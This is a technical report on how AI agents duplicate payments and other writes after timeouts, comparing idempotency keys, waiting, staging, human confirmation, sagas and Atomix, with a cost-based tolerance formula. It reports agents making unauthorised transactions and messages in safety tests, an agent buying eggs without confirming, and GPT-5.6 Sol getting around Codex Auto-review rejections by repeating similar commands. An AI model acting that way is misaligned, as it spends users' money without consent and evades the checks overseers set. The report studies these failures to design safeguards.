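The benefit of keys didn't depend on the harness. With GPT-5.6 Sol in four harnesses, including the minimal one, 35% to 37% of runs with a completed or redelivered write had duplicates on the original services. When keys were available on every write, the rate was 0% in all four harnesses, even without the guard.

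### Waiting instead of using a key

If an agent has no key but knows how long a request can take, it can wait that long and then check whether the request took effect. Li tested this with software that held back an identical retry until a set time after the original request, plus any delay in displaying the effect, and then looked for the effect.

In one set of runs, the original write always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

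| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average time per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
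| Keys, no guard | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys and guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than using keys, because agents sometimes omitted or changed their keys. Waiting increased the average run only from 2.9 to 3.8 minutes. A hotel that promised to complete or cancel every payment within two minutes would therefore give agents a good way to recover without keys.

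Waiting was much less effective when the delay varied. Only 82% of the delayed requests finished within an hour, and any retry made before the original had finished created a duplicate. Li drew the delays from a distribution in which each doubling is equally likely, so on average about 13% of the requests finish between 40 and 80 seconds and another 13% between one and two hours. Extending the wait from one hour to two therefore covers only as many requests as extending it from 40 seconds to 80.

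Li's idealised guard was given the exact finish time of each request. It reached 99% but still took 19.5 minutes on average because it had to wait for slow requests. With a key, the agent can retry immediately because it doesn't matter which copy arrives first.

The exact percentages depend on Li's choice of delays, and a real payment service may rarely take more than a minute. But if the service doesn't publish a limit, the agent can't tell whether it has waited long enough. Li therefore argues that services should document their maximum processing and display delays, and should also accept keys and provide a status query for every write.

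### What current specifications require

None of the specifications in the table requires every service to prevent duplicates.

| Specification | Sending a key | Handling a repeated key |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe v1 | Recommended for all POST requests | Stripe returns the first response for at least 24 hours |
| Stripe v2 | Optional, since Stripe generates a missing key | Stripe keeps a success and retries a failure for 30 days |
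| Idempotency-Key draft | Recommended | The service should return the earlier result |
| Model Context Protocol | No standard key in tool annotations | A tool can carry a hint that repeats are harmless |

Stripe's rules are a commitment about its own service, and they protect an agent only if the agent, or the shop it is using, sends the same key again. Stripe v2 generates a key when a request lacks one, but this is unlikely to help an agent that makes two separate requests, because each would presumably get a different key. Checking is also less reliable in v2 because its lists can lag behind recent changes by default, whereas the main lists in v1 are immediately up to date.

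Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common key format for web services in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Under the draft, clients must not reuse a key for a request with different contents, and services must publish their rules, including when keys expire. Services "should" prevent duplicates and "should" reject a repeat while the original is still running, but "should" allows exceptions. In an earlier version with the same title, Jena and Dalal (2023) used "must" for rejecting such a repeat in one passage.

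According to the draft, a client also can't assume that an unfamiliar service will support keys. An agent that adds a key to every request may therefore get no protection from it. Services that do support keys use different names for them. The draft lists "Idempotency-Key" at Stripe and Adyen, "PayPal-Request-Id" at PayPal, and a field inside the request at Square. The proposal has not become a standard. Its 2025 version expired on 18 April 2026, and the IETF's website lists the latest revision as expired.

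The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four annotations that a tool can carry, including an "idempotent" label for whether repeating a call is harmless. The default is that it is not. All four annotations are only hints, and the software using the tool must not rely on them unless it trusts the server. A false "idempotent" label on a payment tool could lead that software to repeat charges automatically.

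A change in July 2026 made keys more important for MCP tools. Previously, a client could resume a broken reply. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken reply now loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new ID. Read literally, this rule applies to payments too. Because the ID changes, a tool can't use it to recognise the repeat, just as Birrell and Nelson's system couldn't connect two separate calls from the same user. The tool therefore needs a key among its ordinary inputs.

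An optional MCP extension lets a server return an identifier for a long-running task, which the client can use to check the task's progress. This could show that a payment is still running. But if the reply containing the identifier gets lost, the client can't find the task by listing all tasks, because the same revision removed that function.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, Universal Commerce Protocol and Agent Payments Protocol are newer specifications for purchases made by agents. Rules on repeated requests can change between versions, as MCP's have. Before relying on one of these protocols, developers should check the current text for whether the agent must send a key, whether the shop must honour it and for how long, and what happens if a repeat arrives while the first purchase is still in progress.

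### Websites without keys

A browser agent usually can't attach an idempotency key to a request, because it fills in the same forms as a person. It can still use other features of the website or the payment method to make a repeat less harmful.

After an unclear payment, one option is to return to the original shopping cart. Some shops may use an idempotency key derived from the cart's ID, which is one of the methods Stripe suggests. At such a shop, paying twice for the same cart counts as one purchase while the key is valid, but paying for a new cart counts as another purchase. The agent should therefore reload the original cart and check that it still contains one room and hasn't become an order before paying again. This reduces the risk of a duplicate purchase but doesn't remove it, because the agent can't see whether the shop uses such a key, and a cart can look unpaid while the payment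 is still being processed.

A uniqueness rule gives stronger protection because the service enforces it. A theatre can sell seat 14C only once for each performance, so an agent can safely repeat a request for that seat. If it repeats a request for "any seat", it might buy two. Accounting software may also reject a second invoice with the same number. These rules also stop late and redelivered requests from creating duplicates, but the reply to a repeat is often an error such as "seat unavailable". Before choosing another seat, the agent has to check whether its earlier request bought 14C.

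Some services offer a similar rule for updates. LIMBO's ticket service can change a ticket's status only if the current status is the one the agent expects. A hotel could do the same for checkout dates by accepting "change Thursday to Friday" only while the date is still Thursday. If the traveller later moved her checkout to Saturday, a delayed copy of the agent's request would fail instead of changing the date back to Friday.

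A customer reference makes duplicates easier to find, though it doesn't block them. The agent can create a code such as "TRIP-4471", save it, and enter it in the booking form's reference or comments field. If a later search finds one booking with that code, the agent can distinguish it from a room the traveller's partner booked separately. If the search finds two, one is probably a duplicate, and the traveller may still have time to cancel it. Stripe similarly recommends that shops store their own identifier with a payment, so they can match the payment to an order if the original reply never arrives.

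The agent can also limit what the payment method allows. With a single-use card number, a second charge should fail even if the hotel accepts both bookings. The agent has to use the same number for the retry, because a new one would allow another charge. A spending limit can also block the second charge. For example, a card with a $250 limit covers one $200 room but not two.

These limits protect the traveller's money better than they protect the booking. A hotel that collects payment on arrival might reserve two rooms under one card number without charging it. If the hotel first checks the card with a small charge, a single-use number may fail when the hotel later takes the full payment, and the traveller may lose her room. Liu and colleagues note a similar limitation of CapLease, a system that keeps a lasting record of an agent's repeated authorisations: it cannot prevent duplicate effects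 outside the system unless the receiving service makes repeats harmless.

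## Staging, confirming and undoing

Many services neither accept idempotency keys nor block duplicate bookings. An agent using such a service can still limit the damage by leaving the risky write until last, asking a person before making it, or cancelling the extra booking afterwards.

### Leaving one risky step

Staging means doing the reversible work first and leaving the write that is hard to undo, known as the commit step, until everything else is ready. For a $200 hotel room, an agent could proceed like this:

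1. It compares rooms and reads the cancellation terms.
2. It puts one room in the basket and fills in the traveller's name and dates.
3. It drafts an email to the airport shuttle company but doesn't send it.
4. It checks that the price hasn't changed and that she has no other booking for that night.
5. It presses "Pay" once.
6. After confirming the booking, it sends the email.

Any of the first four steps can hang, fail or run twice without costing the traveller anything. If the harness crashes during them, it can start again. If the hotel is full, the agent does not contact the shuttle company.

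Staging reduces the number of steps that can end in an unclear outcome, but it doesn't make the payment itself any safer. If step 5 times out, the agent is as uncertain as it would have been without staging. Suppose 1% of writes time out, independently of each other. A job with five unprotected writes has a 4.9% chance of at least one unclear outcome. If staging leaves only the payment and the email unprotected, the chance falls to 2%.

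Preparation also takes time, and the room may sell out or rise in price in the meantime. Some sellers offer free holds that expire by themselves, which suits agents well because they don't need to cancel a forgotten or duplicated hold.

The reasoning behind staging is older than AI agents. Dispensing cash is one of Gray's "real actions". A database system can cancel its own records but can't take back the cash, so it makes sense to hold the cash until the rest of the transaction is final.

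A related difficulty in designing computers to survive crashes is called the output-commit problem. Such a computer regularly saves its state and, after a crash, resumes from the last saved state. This works for calculations inside the machine, but it doesn't undo effects outside it. If a cash machine pays out $200 and then returns to a state from before the payment, it may pay again. The computer must therefore make sure it can recover the state that led to an output before releasing that output. For an agent, that means saving the planned payment before pressing "Pay", as in the procedure for idempotency keys. Without a key, the harness still has to find out after a crash whether it paid.

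### Asking a person first

An agent can also pause before the commit step and ask the traveller whether to go ahead. Staging helps here too, because by then the agent can show her the exact price, dates and cancellation terms.

OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025. Its instructions, which Willison reproduces in his blog post *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, required the agent to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before adding items to a cart.

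OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on the agent, describes the mistakes that these requests were meant to catch. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 harmful errors, of which eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

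- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed labels from many emails at once, in two separate cases.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain how it measured risk. In a separate evaluation of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it.

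If the agent asks for confirmation in 92% of cases, the risk falls by 90% only if the person stops 98% of the errors she sees (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). If she stops half of them, it falls by 46%. This comparison is rough because the 92% and 90% figures come from different tests, but it shows how much the reduction depends on the person's attention.

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery charges, without asking him to confirm. One case is little evidence of how often this happened. But a product that asks for confirmation 92% of the time will make some purchases without it, and a request to find something can easily lead to a purchase if nothing outside the model blocks the last step.

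OpenAI also designed Operator to refuse some high-risk tasks outright, including banking transactions, and it did so in 94% of the tests meant to trigger a refusal. On certain sensitive sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

### Confirmation in newer agents

OpenAI's later agents have asked for confirmation more reliably on purchases than on actions in general. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that this successor to Operator asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for confirmations in general. Neither card gives the number of tests, so occasional failures on payments remain possible.

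OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what agents did rather than whether they asked for approval. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, though every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models made unauthorised transactions, first without and then with a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval.

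| Model | Without confirmation policy | With confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by more than 80% for each of the three older models and by 37% for Astra, which made far fewer to begin with. With the policy, the four models' rates were within about three percentage points of each other. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't measure how often users get unwanted purchases. Even so, the best model made an unauthorised transaction in about one in 23 tests under the default policy for users.

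The policy helped less with messages. It reduced unauthorised external communication by about a third for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.9% to 8.4%, but only from 1.7% to 1.4% for Astra. An agent that has to ask before paying may therefore still send an unapproved email.

GPT-5.5 may ask for confirmation less often in another company's product, because OpenAI lets developers change the model's confirmation policy. Developers can also enforce confirmation in the software around a model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a model that returns a proposed action, such as a click, to the application using it. The application can hold back a click on "Pay" until the user approves, whether or not the model requests confirmation.

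### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Those requests concern commands and file changes rather than purchases, and people may read a request to spend $200 more carefully.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them mistakes, and the user approves 930, the 70 she rejects could include all ten mistakes or none. To measure fatigue, a company would have to insert deliberately wrong requests in a test, such as a room for the wrong night, and measure what share of them people reject. It could then check whether that share falls as the number of harmless requests rises.

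The confirmation scores in OpenAI's reports measure recall, the share of necessary confirmation requests that the agent makes. Unnecessary requests don't lower the score, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, though its users would probably soon stop reading them. A useful evaluation would also count requests per task. Operator's rule of asking before the purchase but not before filling the cart is sensible because it avoids unnecessary requests.

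Another way to reduce the number of requests is to have a second model approve routine actions. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, does this for certain commands with a feature called Auto-review. If the reviewing model rejects a command, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a rejection in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

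An agent might treat a person's refusal in the same way. If the traveller rejects a hotel payment because the price is too high, the agent could submit the same booking through another website. The software should therefore block the rejected action as well as pass the refusal to the model.

### One approval, several payments

Users usually approve an action before it reaches the layers of software that repeat requests. The traveller approves one payment, the model makes one call to its payment tool, and a library below the model may send that call three times. She won't be asked to approve the repeats because the library doesn't report them to the model.

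Li's experiment shows how hidden retries can bypass a person. Agents could ask a human operator about unclear writes, and without the retry layer they spent an average of 0.6 simulated minutes per run waiting for the operator. With the layer, the average rounded to zero. The layer had already repeated the timed-out writes, so the agents saw less reason to ask.

An approval should allow one intended payment, and the software should record when the agent has used it. If the service accepts idempotency keys, the software can attach one key to the approval and send the same key with every retry. If it doesn't, each retry should need a new approval.

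The second request should also differ from the first. If the agent again asks "Pay $200 for Friday night?", the traveller may approve it, assuming her first answer didn't register. A better request would be "I submitted this payment at 14:02 and received no reply. The hotel may already have charged you. Should I pay again?" None of the five serious mistakes in Operator's tests was a duplicate, so OpenAI's figures don't show how often a person would notice one. A duplicate is harder to spot than a wrong recipient because the price, name and dates are all correct.

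Withdrawing approval may not stop a payment that has already been sent. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check permission when they accept a request from those that check again when the action takes effect. If the hotel uses the first kind, it can still complete a payment it accepted at noon after the traveller withdraws her approval at 12:05. The agent can't promise to cancel a request that another company has already accepted, unless that company offers a way to cancel it.

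### Sagas

When an unwanted action has already happened, the remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this approach its standard form in *Sagas* (1987). The paper deals with long-running database transactions. A database normally locks the records a transaction uses until it finishes, so a long transaction can keep others waiting.

A saga divides the long transaction into shorter steps, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, and each step becomes final as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensating action, *C*₁ to *Cₙ*₋₁. If all goes well, the system runs

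*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*.

If the job fails after step *j*, the system undoes the finished steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₁.

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a rental car, and no car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The car booking needs no compensating action because it is the last step, and the job is complete once it succeeds.

This scheme depends on knowing which steps finished. If the hotel payment times out, the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to cancel. Cancelling just in case may not work, because the hotel can process the cancellation before the booking. For example, the payment might time out at noon and still be running when the agent asks the hotel to cancel at 12:10. The hotel replies that no such booking exists, and at 12:30 the booking goes through. The agent can rely on the cancellation only if it knows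 the original request had already finished.

A cancellation can fail or not be permitted, so Zhu and colleagues also require the service to state in advance how it handles a repeated reversal and what else the agent must cancel first. Their software won't reverse a step while something that depends on it is in place or still pending.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines staging with compensation in a layer of software between an agent and its tools. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email.

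A small program called an adapter wraps each tool and labels the tool's actions. Reversible actions, such as the three reservations, run immediately, and the adapter supplies a way to cancel them. Atomix holds back irreversible actions, such as the email, and reports to the agent that the email is queued. It also holds back changes that it can keep private for a while, such as edits to a local file.

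When the agent finishes, Atomix closes the list of actions so no more can be added. It then waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If everything has succeeded, it sends the email and accepts the reservations as final. If the flight booking has failed, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

Waiting for earlier work to finish matters when several agents share an account, for example when one cancels an order while another changes its delivery address. In a simulated test with four agents working on the same order, unprotected agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Agents using Atomix made none in 100 runs.

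Mohammadi and colleagues also tested emails that should never have gone out. In each of 500 trials, a problem such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated information made the job invalid.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restart from a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as reversible or otherwise misclassified | 300 |

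The saga failed because it could not take back a sent email. Restarting from a saved state failed when it repeated a call that had already sent an email. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none, so the benefit comes from waiting rather than from anything unique to Atomix. All the methods delivered every email in 500 further trials with valid emails.

The last row shows how much depends on the label. For a hotel, the correct label may vary from room to room. Mohammadi and colleagues treat refundable purchases as reversible at a cost and money transfers as irreversible. By that reasoning, an agent could book a flexible rate immediately but should hold back payment for a non-refundable one.

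The zero for Atomix also covers only emails that the adapter had classified before they went out. The researchers separately recorded any cases in which the email provider acted before the adapter had noted the call.

In a broader test, GPT-4.1, an older model, handled 30 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, with faults in 30% of its tool calls. With Atomix, it completed 17 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or unfinished cancellations. With restarting from a saved state, it completed 16 (53%), a difference well within chance, and with the other methods it completed 0–7%. Atomix was therefore no better than restarting at recovering from faults in general, and its advantage was in handling irreversible actions.

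Atomix can't make two irreversible actions happen together. If a job ends with a bank transfer and an email, Atomix has to release one first. If the transfer goes through and the email keeps failing, the job stays half done, and Atomix can only record which part succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues also don't claim that it guarantees exactly one execution after a crash. If the reply to the released transfer gets lost, the agent still can't tell whether the payment went through.

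They compare holding back emails with an established technique called the transactional outbox. With this technique, a booking system saves each outgoing email in the same database transaction as the booking, and a separate program sends it later. This prevents emails about bookings that never happened, but a crash at the wrong moment can still cause an email to be sent twice.

Several other systems aim to reverse an agent's mistakes. One of them, DART, certifies that the agent can return to an earlier state after a failure. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a certificate covers only the agent's side, so it cannot show that a request to another company has ended when the request's status is unknown.

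### What compensation leaves behind

Even a successful refund may leave the traveller worse off. Suppose her agent has booked two rooms and cancels one. The hotel keeps a $20 fee and returns the other $180 a week later. If her account runs low that week, she may be unable to pay a bill, or her bank may charge her for an overdraft, which the hotel will not cover. If the rooms were priced in a foreign currency, the exchange rate may also have changed before the refund arrives.

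A temporary hold on the card can also outlast the booking. After a cancellation, the hotel won't collect the payment, but the bank may take several days to release the hold, and the traveller can't spend that money in the meantime. An agent that reports "cancelled, no charge" should also tell her that her available balance may stay lower until the hold is released.

A follow-up message may not undo a duplicate request. If the agent has sent the shuttle company two requests, it can send a third message asking the company to ignore one. But the company may already have assigned two drivers, and the correction only helps if someone reads it in time. It may also cause a new problem, since "please ignore my earlier request" could refer to either one.

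A refund can go wrong in the same ways as the original payment. Requesting a full refund twice is harmless at services that refund each charge only once, but repeating a partial refund is riskier. If a shop owes a customer $50 of a $200 purchase and its agent repeats the refund after a timeout, the customer may receive $100. If the shop refunds by bank transfer instead, the two transfers may not be linked, and the shop may not get the extra money back.

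An agent may also reverse the wrong action. In one LIMBO job, the agent must refund a duplicate charge but keep the original, and Li counts a refund of the original as damage. When two charges have the same amount and date, the agent has to save the identifier of the one it means to refund. Suppose it refunds the duplicate, gets no reply, and then sees one unrefunded $200 charge on the account. If it refunds that charge too, the customer has paid nothing.

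Cancelling a duplicate is often urgent, so waiting for confirmation can do harm if nobody sees the request. A room with free cancellation until 18:00 may cost $200 to cancel at 18:01. The traveller can avoid this charge by agreeing in advance that the agent may cancel an accidental duplicate after checking that one correct booking will remain.

### Whether agents take more care with irreversible actions

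Many of these safeguards would be less necessary if models were already more cautious with actions they cannot undo. LIMBO found no sign of this caution, as agents repeated writes without checking in 9.6% of irreversible cases and 6.3% of reversible ones.

Li estimated the difference at 3.4 percentage points before rounding, with a 90% interval from −1.6 to +8.5. A negative value would mean that agents took more care with irreversible writes. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that they took less care. It also doesn't establish that the two rates are equivalent, because Li had decided in advance that this would require the whole interval to lie within five points of zero.

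The interval makes it unlikely that agents take much more care with irreversible writes. Even at its favourable end, agents would repeat them without checking only 1.6 points less often than reversible ones. A developer who wants an agent to treat an email differently from a draft should therefore have the software hold the email back or require approval.

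## How strict the tolerance should be

No mechanism described so far prevents every duplicate, so whoever deploys an agent has to decide how many are acceptable. The limit should be stricter when a duplicate costs more. A second hotel room that the traveller can cancel for $5 matters less than one she must pay for in full.

### From cost to a permitted rate

Let *r* be the probability that someone catches a duplicate and reverses it, *c* the cost of doing so, and *L* the loss if nobody does. If the user accepts an expected loss of *B* per action, the highest permitted duplicate rate is

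*p* = *B* / (*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L*).

The part in brackets is the average cost of one duplicate. The table applies the formula to four actions with *B* set at one cent. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Repeated action | *r* | *c* | *L* | Average cost of a duplicate | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page read | 0 | – | $0.001 | $0.001 | No limit |
| $200 charge, usually refundable | 0.95 | $5 | $200 | $14.75 | 1 in 1,475 |
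| $200 charge, unrecoverable | 0 | – | $200 | $200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $20,000 transfer, rarely recoverable | 0.2 | $50 | $20,000 | $16,010 | 1 in 1.6 million |

For the page read, the formula gives 10, so one cent covers ten unnecessary repeats of every read, a number that only an agent stuck in a loop would exceed.

Making the $200 charge unrecoverable makes the limit about 14 times stricter. The $20,000 transfer is 100 times larger than that charge, but its limit is only 80 times stricter because the sender gets the money back in one case out of five.

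The limits are proportional to *B*, so the choice of one cent matters. A person whose agent makes 20 writes a month would lose 20 cents a month on average. A company with a million such users would see losses of $200,000 a month. If every write were a refundable $200 charge, those losses would correspond to about 13,600 duplicates a month, and the company might well want a smaller *B*.

*B* could also grow with the amount. One cent per $200 would allow an expected loss of $1 on a $20,000 transfer and relax its limit to 1 in 16,000. A proportional *B* suits someone who rarely makes large transfers and gets more value from each one, while a fixed *B* suits someone who makes them as routinely as small purchases.

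The permitted rate is the rate in actual use, so whether an agent meets it depends partly on how often charges take effect late. In Li's experiments, frontier models duplicated 56% of the charges that took effect late. An agent that did the same but made no other mistakes would reach the limit for refundable $200 charges if 1 charge in 830 took effect late. It would reach the limit for unrecoverable charges at about 1 in 11,000, and for the large transfers at about 1 in 900,000.

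### How often someone recovers the money

For the refundable charge, $10 of the $14.75 comes from the 5% of duplicates that nobody reverses, so the limit is sensitive to *r*, the share that are reversed. If *r* is 0.9 instead of 0.95, the limit tightens from 1 in 1,475 to 1 in 2,450. If *r* is 0.8, it tightens to 1 in 4,400.

City audits give a rough idea of *r* for payments to suppliers. Kansas City Auditor's *Continuous Auditing* (2021) found $976,284 in duplicate payments over 18 months, of which the city still had to recover about $185,000. That puts *r* at about 0.81, measured in dollars. In Richmond, Virginia, the City Auditor (2021) found 23 duplicate invoices in one financial year. The city had recovered the money for 16 of them before the audit, which was 70% of the invoices and 91% of the money.

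Both figures are probably too high for a traveller using an AI agent. They include only duplicates that somebody found, and a city has accounting staff and auditors looking for them.

Agents rarely repair the damage themselves. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. When a program crashes halfway, the changes it has already made stay in place, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. The crashes came from ordinary errors in the agents' code. In a sample of 200 failed programs, the agent went on to do something harmful in 51 cases, and in 49 of those the damage was still there when it finished.

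A person can't correct a duplicate without learning of it, and the agent's own report usually won't reveal it. *FinalityBench* (2026) simulates an order whose payment appears in four separate systems. The payment processor stores only the current status of each operation, so recording "settled" twice changes nothing there. The company's order system doesn't show the repeat either, so it appears only on the bank statement and in the accounting ledger, as a duplicate entry. A high *r* is therefore realistic only if somebody routinely compares the processor's records with the ledger or the bank's.

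### Losses that an average hides

Two risks with the same expected loss can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the traveller has $300 in her account and her rent is due. A duplicate $200 charge makes the rent payment fail, and her landlord adds a $50 late fee. The refund arrives a week later, too late to prevent the fee. The cost of a recovered duplicate rises from $5 to $55, and that of an unrecovered one from $200 to $250. The average cost is then $64.75, so the limit tightens from 1 in 1,475 to about 1 in 6,500.

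Large losses need a different correction, because losing a given sum hurts more when it is most of a person's savings than when it is a small share. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. Under that assumption, losing $20,000 out of $250,000 is about as bad as the plain dollar figure suggests. For someone with $25,000, the same loss is as bad as losing $40,000 would be if every dollar lost hurt only as much as the first. Using $40,000 for *L* halves the permitted rate for the transfer, to about 1 in 3.2 million.

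*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also multiplies the probability of a violation by its severity, but it leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. In the paper's customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

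The formula also doesn't account for whether duplicates happen one at a time or all at once. On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's UK bank made 75,000 payments twice. The extra payments totaled £130 million, or about $175 million, according to *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021). The original payments came from about 2,000 business customers. RTÉ's *Santander UK hands out £130m in Christmas Day error* quotes the bank as blaming a "technical issue", which may or may not have involved a retry.

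Santander paid the duplicates from its own reserves, so its business customers lost nothing, but the money was hard to recover. LBC's *Santander pays £130m to tens of thousands of people and businesses* (2021) reported that the recipients included employees and suppliers, some with accounts at rival banks, so Santander had to ask those banks for help.

A company that makes a million payments a year and duplicates 1 in 20,000 will make about 50 duplicate payments a year. An incident on Santander's scale once every 1,500 years would give the same long-run average, but few companies would consider the two equally acceptable. Agents are exposed to large incidents of this kind because many users share the same model and harness. If an update adds hidden retries like those in Li's experiment, all of those users' agents start duplicating payments on the same day.

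A company therefore needs a second limit, on how many duplicates one fault can cause before the software stops. If the company can absorb a $100,000 loss from a single incident and each duplicate costs $200, the limit is 500. At 100 payments a minute, a fault that duplicates every payment would reach that limit in five minutes, so the stop has to be automatic. The company can also release each update to a small share of users first.

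### The value of waiting

Irreversible choices have a further drawback, which economists identified in decisions about land. Wilderness can be developed later, but nobody can restore it once it has been built on. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Henry from the same year showed that this asymmetry matters when people expect to learn more about the land's value. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains that a decision-maker who ignores future learning will understate the benefit of preservation. This holds even for someone who judges risks only by their average outcome.

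The same reasoning applies to a payment that has timed out. Suppose the room costs $200 and is non-refundable, and there is a 5% chance that the first payment has gone through or still will. Missing out on the room would cost the traveller $20. If the agent waits an hour, it will know what happened to the first payment, but the price may rise, at an average cost of $1.

| Choice | Expected cost, non-refundable room | Expected cost, room with $5 cancellation |
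|---|---|---|
| Pay again now | $10 | $0.25 |
| Give up | $19 | $19 |
| Wait an hour, then decide | $1 | $1 |

An agent that considered only the first two choices would pay again immediately, since 5% is below the retry threshold derived earlier. For the non-refundable room, waiting is $9 better. For the room with cheap cancellation, the agent should pay again now and cancel if a second booking appears.

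Fisher and Hanemann measure this effect as how much more later information is worth if the choice remains open than if it doesn't. For the non-refundable room, information is worth $10 to an agent that has waited, because it lets the agent avoid the expected cost of a duplicate, and nothing to an agent that has already paid twice. If no new information were expected, waiting would only add $1 to the cost.

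Waiting helps only if the agent can learn something by doing so, which it can't if, for example, the service offers no way to look up a payment. When waiting can help, a target should allow more cases to stay unresolved for a while if the action is irreversible than if it can be undone.

### Arguments against strict limits

Irreversible actions largely need no special treatment, because the cost estimate already accounts for irreversibility. The factor of 14 comes from setting *r* to zero, so an extra penalty would count the same harm twice. A duplicate reminder email is irreversible, but if it costs the recipient only 50 cents' worth of annoyance, the formula allows 1 duplicate in 50. Uncertainty about *r* doesn't justify a penalty either, because the average cost depends only on the average value of *r*. The exception is the value of waiting, which concerns when the agent acts and isn't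 part of the cost of a duplicate.

Leaving something undone can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann study this case, which they call "the sin of omission rather than commission". In their model, an authority that doesn't control pollution in time may lose a lake's fish for good. For an agent, the equivalent is a missed deadline. Suppose a student has to pay a $200 exam fee by midnight, and missing the exam would cost her $2,000. By the same formula, the agent may omit only 1 such payment in 200,000, but it may duplicate 1 in 1,475 if the exam board usually refunds overpayments. A target for this kind of action therefore has to be much stricter on omissions than on duplicates. If the first payment is still unresolved shortly before midnight, the agent should normally pay again.

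Strict limits might also lead agents to ask too many questions. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the size of the payment. Suppose 1% of payments end with an unclear outcome, and without help the agent would duplicate 5% of those, or 1 in 2,000 of all payments. Asking a person about each unclear outcome costs $3, or 3 cents per payment averaged over all payments. For refundable $200 charges, the questions prevent an expected loss of 0.7 cents per payment, so they cost more than they save. For $20,000 transfers, they prevent an expected loss of $8 per payment.

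In Li's tests, which deliberately included many faults, agents without extra safeguards asked the operator roughly one question every 25 runs, an estimate based on their average waiting time. Idempotency keys can further reduce the need for questions.

A stronger objection is that people also pay twice, and nobody expects a clerk to make fewer than one mistake in a million payments. The best measured rate comes from Kansas City, where duplicates made up 0.04% of the $2.5 billion the auditor reviewed. This is a share of dollars, so the share of payments could differ. The payments were large. According to the Kansas City Auditor's *Citywide Duplicate Payments* (2020), the city made more than 100,000 payments totalling $1.7 billion in 2019, an average of up to $17,000 each.

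Other figures are less useful for comparison. The Richmonder's *City review finds almost $5.8 million in duplicate payments* reports that auditors confirmed 50 duplicates among 5,249 invoices. They had picked those invoices because they looked suspicious, so the 1% is not a rate for all payments. Scheer (2026), in *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?*, gives grades for accounts-payable departments, which handle a company's bills. At companies that sell products, a duplicate rate of up to 0.5% is excellent for manual processing, and up to 0.1% is excellent for automated processing. Rates above 1% for manual processing and above 0.3% for automated processing are "fair/poor". These grades reflect what the profession considers acceptable, not how often duplicates happen.

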